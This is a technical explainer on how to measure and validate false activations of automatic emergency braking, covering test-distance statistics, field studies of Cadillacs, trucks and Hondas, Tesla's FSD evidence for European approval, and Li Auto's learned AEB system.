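The argument for judging AEB by net benefit is that a strict ceiling on false braking can lead to more deaths. If engineers delay braking to eliminate the 37 induced crashes, and the system then fails to prevent 100 of the 1,600 crashes it would have prevented, more people get hurt. The usual objection is that different people are hurt. The driver behind didn't buy the system and was in no danger until it braked. The objection is valid, but AEB also protects strangers. A 2017 analysis by Cicchino, reviewed by Anowar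 and colleagues, found that cars with both collision warning and AEB had 59% fewer front-to-rear crashes that injured people in other vehicles.

A better argument against relying on net benefit is that a system can pass the test even after a change that makes it worse. Suppose engineers make AEB brake slightly earlier, which prevents 20 more crashes a year but causes 40 more. The system still passes because it prevents far more crashes than it causes, even though the change added 20 crashes a year. Engineers should therefore compare each setting with the next best one, as well as with a car that has no AEB.

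A ceiling is also easier to check before release, because shadow mode can count false activations. The benefit depends on how customers drive and whether they leave the system on, which carmakers learn mostly after the sale. It makes sense to set a ceiling for each level of severity and, within it, choose the setting that prevents the most crashes on balance. But the ceiling can't be arbitrarily strict, because a carmaker has to drive far enough to show that the system meets it, and no test fleet could do that for one false activation per 560 million kilometres.

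## How many kilometres are needed to show it

If a system brakes falsely once per million kilometres on average, a test fleet still has a 37% chance of driving a million kilometres without a false activation. Such a result is therefore poor evidence that the rate is below one per million. How much further the fleet has to drive depends on the risk the carmaker will accept of passing a bad system by luck.

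### From a clean record to an upper bound

The usual calculation, which also appears in an annex to ISO 21448, assumes that false activations follow a Poisson distribution. At an average of *r* false activations per kilometre, the chance of exactly *k* of them in *M* kilometres is

*P(k) = e^(−rM) × (rM)^k / k!*

If there are no false activations, *k* is zero and the chance is *e^(−rM)*. For a system exactly at the limit, this chance falls to 5% when *rM* reaches 3.0. Driving *M* kilometres without a false activation therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/*M*. To claim a rate below one per million kilometres, the fleet has to drive 3.0 million kilometres without a false activation.

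A test plan can also allow a few events in exchange for more driving. The table keeps the same limit and the same confidence.

| False activations allowed | Distance needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million km | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million km | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 million km | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10.5 million km | 57% | over 99% |
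| 12 | 19.4 million km | 82% | over 99% |

The zero-event test requires the fewest kilometres, but a system with half the permitted false-alarm rate fails it 78% of the time. A carmaker whose system is moderately better than the limit should plan for closer to 20 million kilometres than 3 million.

The number of events allowed has to be fixed before the test starts. If a team plans for zero events but extends the test to 4.7 million kilometres after one event and to 6.3 million after a second, a system exactly at the limit has a 9% chance of passing at some point, not 5%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test of this kind. Sequential tests let engineers check the result as they go, but they rarely finish sooner. To need fewer kilometres than the zero-event test at 99% confidence, a sequential test would have to fail a good system more than 92% of the time.

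ISO 21448 prescribes no confidence level. Its example uses 67%, which cuts the distance to 1.1 million kilometres, while 99% raises it to 4.6 million. A confidence level of 95% means that a system at the limit would pass the test one time in twenty, not that a system that has passed is 95% likely to be within the limit.

The number of false activations matters as much as the distance driven. Ten million kilometres with no false activations support a rate below 0.3 per million kilometres, but with 14 they only support a rate below 2.2. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* defines the result of Li Auto's silent trial as a ratio of correct to false activations, which gives no such bound without the counts.

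### Why deaths take so much longer to count

The best-known calculation of this kind is for self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that these cars would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than American drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

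Showing that the cars' death rate was 20% lower than the human one would take even more driving. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it existed, they would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. If the improvement were only 5%, they would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". But reported crashes are far more common than deaths, so the same formula gives only 1.6 million failure-free miles for them, which the hundred cars could cover in a month.

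A test fleet can feasibly drive enough kilometres to show a low rate of false activations. One per million kilometres is about 150 times the American death rate per kilometre, so the same hundred cars could drive the required 3.0 million kilometres in a month. This is partly why distance-based testing is still used for driver assistance. According to Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, it is the current approach for systems up to Level 2, but it would take too long and cost too much for higher levels.

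The limits in the previous section require very different test distances. To show a rate of one false activation per 2.3 million kilometres, the hundred cars would need to drive 6.9 million kilometres without a false activation, which would take about ten weeks. For one per 560 million, they would need 1.7 billion, which would take 48 years. The hypothetical fleet of 500,000 customer cars, running the software in shadow mode, could drive 1.7 billion kilometres in twelve weeks and 3.0 million in under four hours. For a carmaker with a fleet that size, the problem is covering varied conditions rather than enough distance, because four hours on a dry June day would include no snow or dark winter evenings.

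False activations are also quick to count because the count doesn't measure whether they cause harm. Showing that they cause no more than one crash per 200 million kilometres would take 600 million kilometres without such a crash. A carmaker that counts false activations instead still has to assume how many of them lead to a crash.

### Repeated events at one bridge

The Poisson model assumes that the expected number of events grows in proportion to distance and that one event does not make another more likely. Real false activations often break both assumptions.

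Suppose a fleet drives 20 million kilometres and has 12 false activations. By the table, this is just enough to support a rate below one per million kilometres (the upper bound is 0.97). An engineer then maps the events and finds that eight happened at the same motorway bridge, which several of the cars pass on the way to work, and the other four happened in four different places.

The fleet really met five problems, and one of them counted eight times. A common rough correction is to square the number of events in each cluster, add up the squares and divide by the total number of events:

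*(8² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) / 12 = 5.7*

The 20 million kilometres then provide about as much information as 3.5 million kilometres with 2.1 independent events, a drive 5.7 times shorter. The upper bound rises to about 1.8 events per million kilometres, and the system fails.

The opposite mistake is worse. If none of the cars had commuted over that bridge, the fleet would have recorded four false activations, giving an upper bound of 0.46 per million. Nobody would have known that this bound needed correcting until customers had false activations on bridges like it.

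A few vehicles can dominate a count in the same way. In Gong and Wang's London study, one bus out of 20 produced 27 of the 63 false activations, so leaving it out would cut the count by 43%. Recalculating the rate without each vehicle in turn, and then without each location, is an easy way to spot this, but it can't reveal faults that no test vehicle had. If one car in a hundred leaves the factory with a badly aligned radar, a test with 20 cars has an 82% chance of including none with the fault, however far they drive. A given distance is therefore better evidence when it is spread over more cars.

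### Errors in the labels

The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every false activation, but they can miss some, such as braking for a ghost object. If they catch only 80%, the upper limit supported by a record with no labelled false activations is 1.25 times higher than it appears. The distance without a labelled false activation needed to support a limit of one per million kilometres then rises from 3.0 to 3.75 million kilometres.

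Errors in the other direction complicate this. Suppose the software issues 200 brake commands in 10 million kilometres and reviewers label 25 of them false. The carmaker has a random sample checked again with video, and finds that the reviewers catch 80% of false activations and wrongly reject 5% of justified ones. If *F* is the true number of false activations, then

*0.80 × F + 0.05 × (200 − F) = 25*

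so *F* is 20, and the rate is 2.0 per million instead of 2.5.

This correction is only as reliable as the second check. If the 5% came from reviewers rejecting five of 100 justified activations, its 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Putting those limits into the equation gives about 28 and 4 false activations, respectively. Because justified activations greatly outnumber false ones, even a small error rate on them has a large effect on the result. The carmaker would do better to have all 200 events checked again than to correct the total.

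A labelling rule that errs only towards "false", which Betschinske and Peters aimed for, needs no correction. It can only overcount false alarms, so the upper bound stays valid. However, the overcount means that a good system may need more kilometres to pass, or may fail.

### Matching the intended market

A test has to include about the same mix of roads, weather and traffic as customers' driving. If it doesn't, engineers can divide the test driving into groups (strata), calculate the false-alarm rate for each, and weight each rate by that group's share of customers' driving. The figures below are invented.

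| Road type | Test distance | False activations | Rate per million km | Share of customers' driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 8 million km | 4 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Rural road | 1.5 million km | 3 | 2 | 35% |
| City street | 0.5 million km | 5 | 10 | 25% |

Dividing 12 events by 10 million kilometres gives 1.2 per million kilometres. Weighting the three rates by the last column gives 3.4, nearly three times the unweighted rate. The unweighted rate is lower because test drivers cover distance fastest on motorways, where the software has the fewest chances to make errors.

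The weighted figure is also imprecise, because most of it comes from five events in the city. Stratified sampling deals with this by setting the distance for each group in advance. The most efficient split makes each group's distance proportional to its share of customers' driving multiplied by the square root of its rate, which here puts half the test kilometres in the city. With the same total of 10 million kilometres, this split would reduce the standard error of the estimate from 1.2 to 0.5 per million.

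Weighting can't help with conditions in which the test cars hardly drove. If 5% of customers' driving is on snow and the fleet covered only 100,000 snowy kilometres without an event, the upper bound for snow is 30 per million kilometres. That alone could add 1.5 per million to the overall rate. Splitting the data by three road types, four kinds of weather, day and night, and ten countries gives 240 groups, so 3 million kilometres spread evenly would leave 12,500 for each.

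Betschinske and colleagues found no published work that justified a shorter road test by driving mostly on routes that provoke false braking and then weighting the results down to match normal driving. A route has too many features to describe in a simple distribution, and a feature that coincided with earlier failures may not have caused them. They see one safe way to shorten the test, which is to skip conditions in which the system is certain to be switched off.

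### New software and old kilometres

Strictly speaking, kilometres driven with an earlier version of the software don't count towards a new one. Betschinske and colleagues point out that even small changes can shift a system's behaviour significantly. A thousand customer cars, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year, need about ten weeks to cover 3.0 million kilometres, so a carmaker that updates its software every three months would spend most of its time requalifying it.

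Replay can restore much of the lost evidence. If only the software has changed, and replay reproduces what the car does on the road, the 3.0 million recorded kilometres can count for the new version too. The recordings must be complete drives that nobody used to develop the fix. Even drives held back for final checks become less reliable as a test each time they are reused. If ten versions are all exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 40%.

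Replaying old recordings is unreliable when the hardware changes. A sensor's resolution and mounting position affect what it detects, and vehicle vibration can too, so recordings from a saloon may not be valid for a van with the same software. The supplier ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded. Betschinske and colleagues could find no details of how this works and no other method that does it. Old recordings also go out of date as traffic changes.

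Another way to use old evidence is Bayesian statistics, in which engineers start with a belief about the rate and update it as the cars drive. If they start by treating all rates as equally likely, the cars must drive the usual 3.0 million kilometres without a false alarm to show a rate below one per million kilometres. With Jeffreys' prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to rates near zero, the distance is 1.9 million kilometres, about a third less, with no new evidence. If engineers decide that the old version's record counts as 2 million kilometres without a false alarm, the new version needs only 1.0 million more under the first starting belief. However, there is no standard method for deciding how much the old record should count.

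It is still reasonable to count prior evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a reliability researcher's mailing-list reply to Kalra and Paddock, objects that nobody develops a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. The useful question is then how much confidence the driving adds. But the reply concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

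### Small counts

Engineers often want to know only whether the new version is better than the old one. Suppose the old version braked falsely six times in 3 million kilometres and the new one twice in another 3 million. This threefold difference is weak evidence of improvement, because if the two versions were equally good, eight events would split at least this unevenly 29% of the time. Each version would have to drive about 37 million kilometres to reveal a true halving, from 1.0 to 0.5 false brakings per million kilometres, by Kalra and Paddock's standards of 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success.

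Replaying both versions on the same drives makes the comparison more precise because it removes differences in traffic. If the new version removes four of the old one's six false activations and adds none, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is 12.5%. That is stronger evidence of an improvement than the 29% from separate drives, but it is still weak.

A large simulation can also contain too few harmless cases to measure the false-activation rate precisely. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* ran 200,000 trials in which the vehicle ahead braked. In all but 18, the two vehicles would have collided without intervention, so only those 18 could produce a false activation. The software braked in four of them, or 22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 48%. The paper calls this a "thin sample". Its crossing trials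 included 71,497 harmless runs, and the software braked in 799 of them, which gives a much narrower interval of 1.04% to 1.20%.

The lead-vehicle trials also had a precision of 99.99%, since nearly every brake command came in a run that was heading for a crash. On its own, that figure makes false braking look almost absent. Neither percentage converts into a rate per kilometre, because the researchers chose how often each situation occurred. The narrow interval for crossings covers only random variation within the simulation, and real pedestrians may behave differently.

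### Extrapolating from near-triggers

For every false activation, there are many moments when the system almost braked unnecessarily. Engineers can use these near-triggers to estimate how often false activations occur, using extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists also use to estimate rare floods. To do this, they need a score for how close the system came to braking. In studies of collisions, researchers often use the brake threat number, which is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash divided by the deceleration available, so a value of 1 means that only full braking will avoid the crash.

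One approach keeps only the highest score in each block of driving. The other, called peaks over threshold, keeps every score above a chosen level and so wastes less data. If *N* scores exceed the threshold, the expected number that exceed it by at least *y* is

*N × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)*

where *σ* is the typical size of an excess and *ξ* describes how quickly the tail thins out. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *N × e^(−y/σ)*.

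Suppose the system brakes when its score reaches 1.0. In a million kilometres, 400 harmless moments score above 0.6, and the tail fitted to them has scale *σ* = 0.05 and shape *ξ* = 0. The estimate is then 400 × *e*^(−8), or 0.13 false activations per million kilometres. But 400 scores determine *ξ* only to within about ±0.1, and at *ξ* = 0.1 the estimate rises to 1.1 per million. If the method's assumptions hold, that is still tighter than the Poisson bound, which is 3.0 per million after a million kilometres without a false activation.

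The most doubtful assumption is that near-triggers and false activations have the same causes. A pedestrian who walks close to the kerb may produce a smooth range of scores, some of which pass the trigger. But when the radar suddenly registers an overhead sign as an obstacle, the score may jump from 0 to 1.0 without producing any near-triggers, and the extrapolation will miss it. Consecutive scores also depend on each other, since one slow approach can exceed the threshold in dozens of frames. *Using extreme value theory to evaluate the leading pedestrian interval* (2023), a study of road crossings, models each extreme as dependent on the one before, but it is simpler to count each approach once, at its peak.

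Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that the choice of score also significantly changes the conclusions drawn from the same data. In a related thesis, *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung (2017) got better results from a measure tied to the point where a collision becomes unavoidable than from one tied to the collision itself.

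In the most relevant published check, *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson applied the method to a 250,000-kilometre field test and got estimates that were reasonable against statistics for rear-end crashes. Driving that distance without a crash would show only that crashes are rarer than one per 83,000 kilometres, while Americans have about one rear-end crash per 2.3 million kilometres. The method therefore estimated a rate far too low to establish by counting crashes over that distance. But this was one comparison, and it covered human drivers' collisions, which build up gradually as a gap closes. It provides little evidence about a system that suddenly mistakes a sign for a car.

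There is less evidence for extrapolating false activations. Schrimpf, Betschinske and Peters (2024), in *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions*, developed a score for how close an emergency system comes to intervening, but left the validation of the extrapolation to later work. *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) tested a method for choosing the threshold on field data from Volvo Cars, but it also predicts collisions rather than false activations. A carmaker could already use near-triggers to spot a version that is getting worse before it has produced enough false activations to count. Before replacing the 3.0 million kilometres with an extrapolation, the carmaker would have to show on an older system that the method predicts the false activations that later occurred.

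## Measuring false alarms when the system is switched on

Once a system is live, false activations slow real cars, so engineers can measure how long the braking lasts, how much speed the car loses and how the driver reacts. Shadow mode cannot show any of these. But live braking can also change what happens next, so if no crash follows, a reviewer cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the braking prevented a crash or none was going to happen.

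### Video from a few vehicles, numbers from many

In a field operational test, researchers fit cameras and recorders to a limited number of vehicles, and drivers use the vehicles as normal for months. Reviewers can see from the recordings what a vehicle braked for, but the equipment is expensive and the files are large. One American trial with 150 trucks produced 188 terabytes of data.

Telematics studies use the mobile connection already built into customers' cars. The car sends short records of its speed, pedal use and distance to the vehicle ahead. Nobody has to install anything, so a study can cover thousands of cars, but the records usually contain no video. In one study of GM cars, the record of each braking event consisted of 50 rows of numbers.

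Without video, engineers look for signals that tend to accompany false activations. Each of these can mislead in both directions.

| Signal | When it wrongly suggests a false activation | When it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| The driver presses the accelerator | Hard braking pushes the driver's foot onto the pedal, or an impatient driver overrides braking that was needed | The driver is too startled to react, or the car disables the accelerator |
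| The record shows no object in the path | The sensors lost track of a real object | The system braked for a ghost object, which looks real in the record |
| The driver does not brake | The driver was distracted, or left the braking to the system | The driver was already braking for something else, or braked in surprise |
| The system quickly releases the brakes | A brief touch of the brakes was enough, or the vehicle ahead moved away | The system kept "seeing" the object until the car had almost reached it |

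### 1,021 Cadillacs without video

In *Field Study of Light-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, Flannagan, LeBlanc and colleagues (2018) followed 1,021 Cadillacs from the 2015 model year for about a year. The owners had agreed to let GM's OnStar service send data from their cars. The cars covered 11.9 million miles (19.1 million kilometres) and had both AEB and a brake assist that adds force when the driver stamps on the pedal. These activated 1,237 times. The car braked by itself in 979 of these events, or 51 per million kilometres. The other 258 involved only brake assist.

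Drivers may not have noticed most of these events. In 668 of them the car was traveling at 10 mph or less, and another 199 lasted only 0.08 seconds, the shortest time the recorder could register. The researchers focused on the remaining 370. Even in these, AEB acting alone reduced the car's speed by less than 1 mph on average.

How many of the 370 braking events were false could not be determined from the data. Each record covered four seconds and stopped when the system released the brakes, so it left out whether the vehicle ahead then turned off or the driver sped up again. The recorder took a sample every 0.08 seconds, but the signal for a collision warning lasted 0.04 seconds, so Flannagan and colleagues estimate that the recorder missed about half of the warnings that came before the braking.

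The same group had already spent a year collecting forward collision and lane departure warnings from almost 2,000 GM vehicles, in a study published in 2016. They sorted the collision warnings by what the vehicle ahead was doing, whether it left the lane and whether the driver steered around it, with a separate category for targets that were probably false. Automatic braking is much less common than warnings, so the braking study had fewer events to sort. It also had only four seconds of data on each, and the researchers used a simpler scheme based on whether each vehicle was slowing down, speeding up, holding its speed or standing still. This scheme had no category for a target that did not exist.

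In 100 of their 370 events, AEB acted alone for something stationary while the driver was holding a steady speed or accelerating. These events are suspect because some of the drivers may have been about to steer around a parked car, and others may have been passing a metal plate or a sign. The researchers also found many events with a stationary target in which the closing speed changed by an implausible amount, possibly because the system had switched from a moving target to a stationary one. Video would have shown what happened in most of these cases.

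Driver braking was no better a guide to false alarms. The researchers excluded one of the five models, the SRX, because its automatic braking moves the pedal, so they could not tell whether the driver was also pressing it. In the other four, drivers did not brake in 138 of 286 events (48%). A rule that counted an event as false whenever the driver did not brake would label all 138 false. But these events lasted only 0.29 seconds on average, so many were over before a driver could have reacted.

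### Looking for repeats

Flannagan and colleagues looked for places where AEB had activated more than once, since a bridge or sign that causes one false activation will probably cause more. They found 55 such places. At 49 of them, nearly all driveways or car parks, the average speed was below 10 mph. Street-level photographs of the six faster locations showed no overpass or other obvious cause. AEB never activated in two different cars at the same place, and the researchers concluded that unwanted braking caused by particular locations was not a significant problem.

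That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The 1,021 cars were spread over 46 states, an average of 22 per state, so two of them would seldom have driven under the same bridge. The check could find a false activation that recurred on one driver's commute, but it would miss one at a bridge that each car passed only once. A carmaker with half a million cars on the road could run the same check much more effectively.

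The researchers also examined the 20 events in which the car lost the most speed, between 9.5 and 35.6 mph. Two were crashes, 17 involved a slowing vehicle ahead, and one was a possible unwanted activation. The ranking included speed lost through the driver's own braking, so a false activation in which only the system braked was less likely to reach the top 20 than a real emergency in which both did. If the top 20 missed no severe false activations, one such event in 19.1 million kilometres supports a rate below 0.25 per million kilometres, by the Poisson method described earlier.

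The study does provide good evidence on how many drivers switch AEB off. The system was fully on for 96.4% of driving time, and only 17 of the 1,021 cars (1.7%) made most of their trips with it off. In the hypothetical fleet described earlier, if false braking led 2.3% of drivers to turn AEB off, their loss of protection would do as much harm as the crashes caused by false braking. The share of these Cadillacs that usually had AEB off, for any reason, was below 2.3%. However, the owners were volunteers with an average age of 58, and 44% of their cars had no activations.

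### 150 trucks with video

In *Field Study of Heavy-Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems*, Grove, Atwood and colleagues (2016) fitted 150 American trucks from seven companies with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. Over 3.2 million miles (5.2 million kilometres), the trucks' safety systems produced about 885,000 warnings and braking events. Reviewers watched video of 6,000 of them, including all 264 AEB activations.

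The reviewers saw the 20 seconds before each activation and a short period after it. They called an activation false if the radar seemed to be tracking something that was not a valid object, or was in another lane. They called it "advisory" if the object was real but the driver did not have to take evasive action. The rest came before a safety-critical event, meaning a crash or a situation in which someone had to act to avoid one. The trucks had systems from two manufacturers, which the report calls Company A and Company B.

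| AEB activations | Company A (234) | Company B (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Before a safety-critical event | 31% | 60% |
| Advisory: real object, no evasive action needed | 68% | 13% |
| False: no valid object, or one in another lane | 0.4% | 27% |

Which company has the lower share of false activations depends on how "false" is defined. If advisory activations are not counted as false, 1 of Company A's 234 activations was false, compared with 8 of Company B's 30. That difference is too large to be chance, although the 95% interval for Company B runs from 14% to 44%. If "false" means any braking that was not required, advisory activations count too, and the ranking reverses, with about 69% of Company A's activations false, compared with 40% of Company B's. This broader definition also raises the overall rate from 1.7 false activations per million kilometres to about 33.

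Advisory braking could matter more to the driver behind than false activations do. The false activations averaged 0.1 seconds for Company A, with no measurable deceleration, and 0.29 seconds for Company B, with mild braking. The other activations averaged 0.8 to 1.9 seconds, depending on the category and company, and the trucks lost 6 to 11 mph, partly because the drivers also braked. Even so, a count limited to invalid objects leaves out most of the unneeded braking that a following driver would notice.

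Because these durations differ between systems, a quick release is an unreliable sign of a false activation. A half-second cut-off would have picked out false activations fairly well in the trucks, but it would have labelled most events in the Cadillacs false, since most lasted less than half a second. Engineers would have to set the cut-off separately for each system, using events already checked on video.

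The trucks also had an alert for stationary objects, and it was almost always wrong. Reviewers judged 222 of 227 sampled alerts false for Company A and 220 of 227 for Company B. The radar had often picked up an overhead structure or something beside a curve. The trucks gave 8,604 of these alerts in total, and a false one came roughly every 620 kilometres.

Svenson, Grove and colleagues explain in *Using Naturalistic Data to Evaluate Heavy Vehicle Crash Avoidance Systems Performance* that AEB on these trucks did not brake for stopped objects. If it had braked every time the stationary-object alert sounded, the trucks would have had more than 8,000 false braking events instead of nine. The count was low partly because the trucks lacked automatic braking for stopped vehicles, which drivers would surely want. The result cannot be applied to newer systems that do brake for stationary objects.

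Video review is reliable enough to reveal all this, though reviewers disagree about borderline events. The main limit is time. A newer American truck dataset (NHTSA, 2025) contains 236,665 forward-facing activations from 150 drivers over 1.9 million miles. One person spending a minute on each would need about two years to watch them all. Grove and colleagues reviewed every braking event and a sample of the warnings, which is a sensible compromise.

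### 194 braking events in Hondas

A small open example comes from comma.ai, whose customers fit its camera device to their own cars. The device records video of the road and the messages on the car's internal network. In a blog post from around 2019, *A data driven approach to evaluate driving assistance features*, the company used these recordings to examine AEB in Hondas with a Bosch system.

The engineers first had to identify the network message that showed AEB was braking. They drove a Honda Accord towards a dummy vehicle several times, until the car braked each time, and compared the recordings. They then searched 1.04 million miles (1.7 million kilometres) of customers' driving for the same message and found 308 events. They excluded those in which the system never requested more than 2 metres per second squared of braking, which left 194.

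The engineers replayed all 194 events and judged ten to be false, which is 5% of the events and 6.0 per million kilometres. With only ten false events, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 2.9 to 11 per million kilometres. The car braked once for a steel plate in the road, once for a light plastic container and twice for metal structures overhead. In the other six cases, the vehicle ahead was turning off and the driver was trying to pass it.

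Because the engineers reviewed every event, their data also provide a rare test of whether the absence of driver braking is a reliable sign of a false activation. The driver never touched the brake in 14 of the 194 events, and five of those 14 were false activations. Counting all 14 as false would therefore misclassify nine events. Reviewing only those 14 would miss the other five false activations in the data and halve the measured rate.

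A random sample of the unflagged events would correct this bias on average, but it works poorly with such small numbers. If the engineers had reviewed the 14 flagged events and a random fifth of the other 180, they would have had about a one in three chance of finding none of the five false activations among those 180. With a few hundred events, it is better to watch them all.

The cut-off at 2 metres per second squared may have excluded other false activations. If 5% of the 114 excluded events were false, that would add about six. The real number could be higher, since false braking in the trucks tended to be weak.

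The table puts the three fleets side by side.

| Fleet | Distance | Automatic braking per million km | Evidence for each event | Judged false per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadillacs | 19.1 million km | 51 | Four seconds of numbers | No overall count |
| Trucks | 5.2 million km | 51 | Video of road and driver | 1.7, or about 33 with advisory braking |
| Hondas | 1.7 million km | 116, without mild braking | Replay of video and car data | 6.0, or 2.4 without turning vehicles |

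The Hondas' rate of 6.0 can be compared with the trucks' 1.7 only after someone applies one definition of a false alarm to every individual event. The Honda rate includes six events in which the car braked for a turning vehicle. Grove and colleagues would probably have called these advisory, because the vehicle was real. Without them, the Honda rate falls to 2.4, which rests on four events and is not meaningfully different from 1.7.

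### Tesla's evidence for European approval

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways and city streets. It does not comply with the UN regulation for such systems, so Tesla asked for exemptions in Europe. In its 2026 evidence file, *Article 39*, Tesla argues that driving with FSD is at least as safe as driving without it.

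Study 2 in the file compares how often AEB activates when FSD is on and when a person drives a Tesla that has AEB and other active safety features. Tesla summarises the North American result as 74 to 84% fewer activations with FSD. The table gives activations per *million miles* in 2025, with the number of events in brackets where that number is small.

| Type of road | North America, manual | North America, FSD | Europe, manual | Europe, FSD |
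|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 119 | 31 | 113 | 8 (4 events) |
| Arterial (main through road) | 176 | 34 | 304 | 7 (1 event) |
| Urban collector (busier town street) | 231 | 44 | 454 | 119 (27 events) |
| Local access road | 344 | 56 | 654 | 683 (37 events) |

Study 2 does not separate false activations from correct ones. Tesla reasons that AEB intervenes only when a crash is likely, so fewer activations mean fewer near misses. The activation rate is a reasonable rough measure of how often cars get into danger. But using it this way assumes that false activations are rare enough to ignore, so the result cannot be evidence that they are rare.

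A made-up example shows how the number of activations can fall without any improvement in false alarms. Suppose AEB activates 100 times per million kilometres of manual driving, 95 times correctly and 5 times falsely for overhead signs and road plates. A Level 2 system that keeps a longer gap and brakes earlier gets into fewer emergencies, so correct activations fall to 15. The car still encounters the same signs and plates, so there are still 5 false activations. Total activations have fallen by 80% and precision has dropped from 95% to 75%, but the false-activation rate has not changed.

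The published totals don't separate false activations from justified ones, and the size of Tesla's fleet makes this omission more important. Manually driven Teslas in North America had about 4.7 million AEB activations in the period studied. If 5% were false, as in the Hondas, that would be more than 230,000 false activations. The true share could be much lower or much higher.

Counting AEB events also leaves out most phantom braking by FSD. When FSD slows the car for a shadow, it uses its ordinary braking, and AEB need not activate. Study 2 separately counts braking harder than 3 metres per second squared, which on North American highways fell from 1.8 to 0.8 events per 1,000 miles. But that count mixes necessary and unnecessary braking too, and the threshold could miss many of the slowdowns that Tesla drivers have reported to the US regulator. For example, it would exclude a car that loses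 20 mph evenly over three seconds, because that car decelerates at just under 3 metres per second squared.

### What Tesla could not control for

Tesla separates the results by road type, but acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. It says these factors could affect when drivers choose to use FSD, and that readers should treat the results as associations rather than proof of cause.

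The effect could be large. On urban collector roads in North America, manual driving had 231 activations per million miles. Suppose a tenth of that driving is difficult and has 1,500 activations per million miles, while the rest is easy and has 90, for an average of 231. If drivers use FSD only for the easy part, the rate with FSD will be 90 activations per million miles, 61% lower than 231, even if FSD makes no difference to safety.

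Drivers' choices about when to use FSD would have to be very skewed to explain the whole fall from 231 to 44 activations per million miles. In this example, the difficult tenth of driving would need a rate of about 1,900, more than 40 times the rate in easy driving. So FSD probably reduces AEB activations somewhat, but the data cannot show by how much.

The European comparison also involved different drivers, with Tesla's trained engineering drivers using FSD and ordinary customers driving the other cars. The file's overview gives AEB rates in Europe as 77 to 97% lower with FSD, but its regression gives a 70% reduction on urban collector roads, and on local access roads the rate was slightly higher than in manual driving. The local-road rate comes from 37 events in 54,000 miles, and its 95% interval of 481 to 941 events per million miles is compatible with a moderate reduction or a substantial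 increase. The highway and arterial figures are based on five events in total.

The engineering fleet had only 69 AEB activations across the four types of road. One reviewer could watch recordings of all of them in a few days and label each one, as comma.ai did with 194. That would give an actual count of false AEB activations with FSD on, though over few kilometres. Finding FSD's own phantom braking would require a wider search that included milder slowdowns with nothing ahead.

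As of early December 2026, the EU had neither approved nor rejected FSD. The Netherlands had approved it by the end of April, and seven other countries had granted national approvals by October, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). In November the Dutch authority accepted a change that lowers the maximum by which the software can exceed speed limits from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026).

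EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states. Italy's endorsement brought the number to 12, according to *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026). The responsible committee could vote on 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels.

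## Li Auto's move from shadow mode to live braking

Carmakers rarely publish how they move a system from shadow mode to live braking. Li Auto has done so for an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system that learns from driving data when to brake. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* describes the system's training, its testing in a simulator and over 10 million kilometres in shadow mode, and its use over more than a billion kilometres with braking enabled.

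Li Auto calls this the first learned AEB in mass production, though that depends on how much of the system has to be learned to count. In July 2024, its rival Nio began sending customers an AEB update based on human driving experience, according to CnEVPost's *Nio Brings Enhanced AEB Function Based on End-to-end Tech to Its Cars* (2024).

### Learning from a billion windows

Li Auto's older automatic emergency braking (AEB) system used hand-written rules, such as a time-to-collision threshold. The new model calculates the probability that the car should brake now. Its input is the last 60 frames, about three seconds, of positions, speeds and accelerations for the car and nearby road users.

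People had labelled only 10,000 events, which gave about a million windows. The fleet could supply a thousand times as many without labels, so Li Auto trained two models together, a "teacher" that labels windows and a "student" that learns from those labels:

1. Train a preliminary model on the human labels and find the windows it still gets wrong. There were about 70,000. Many lie close to the moment of braking, where reviewers with different tolerances for risk disagree. Li Auto drops these labels and moves the windows to the unlabelled pool.
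2. Have the teacher label the unlabelled windows, and train the student on them.
3. Test the student on the remaining human labels, and adjust the teacher so that its labels improve the student's results.
4. Compare the teacher's labels with TTC. If the teacher is more than 90% confident that the car should brake, but TTC is over 10 seconds, discard the label and penalise the teacher.

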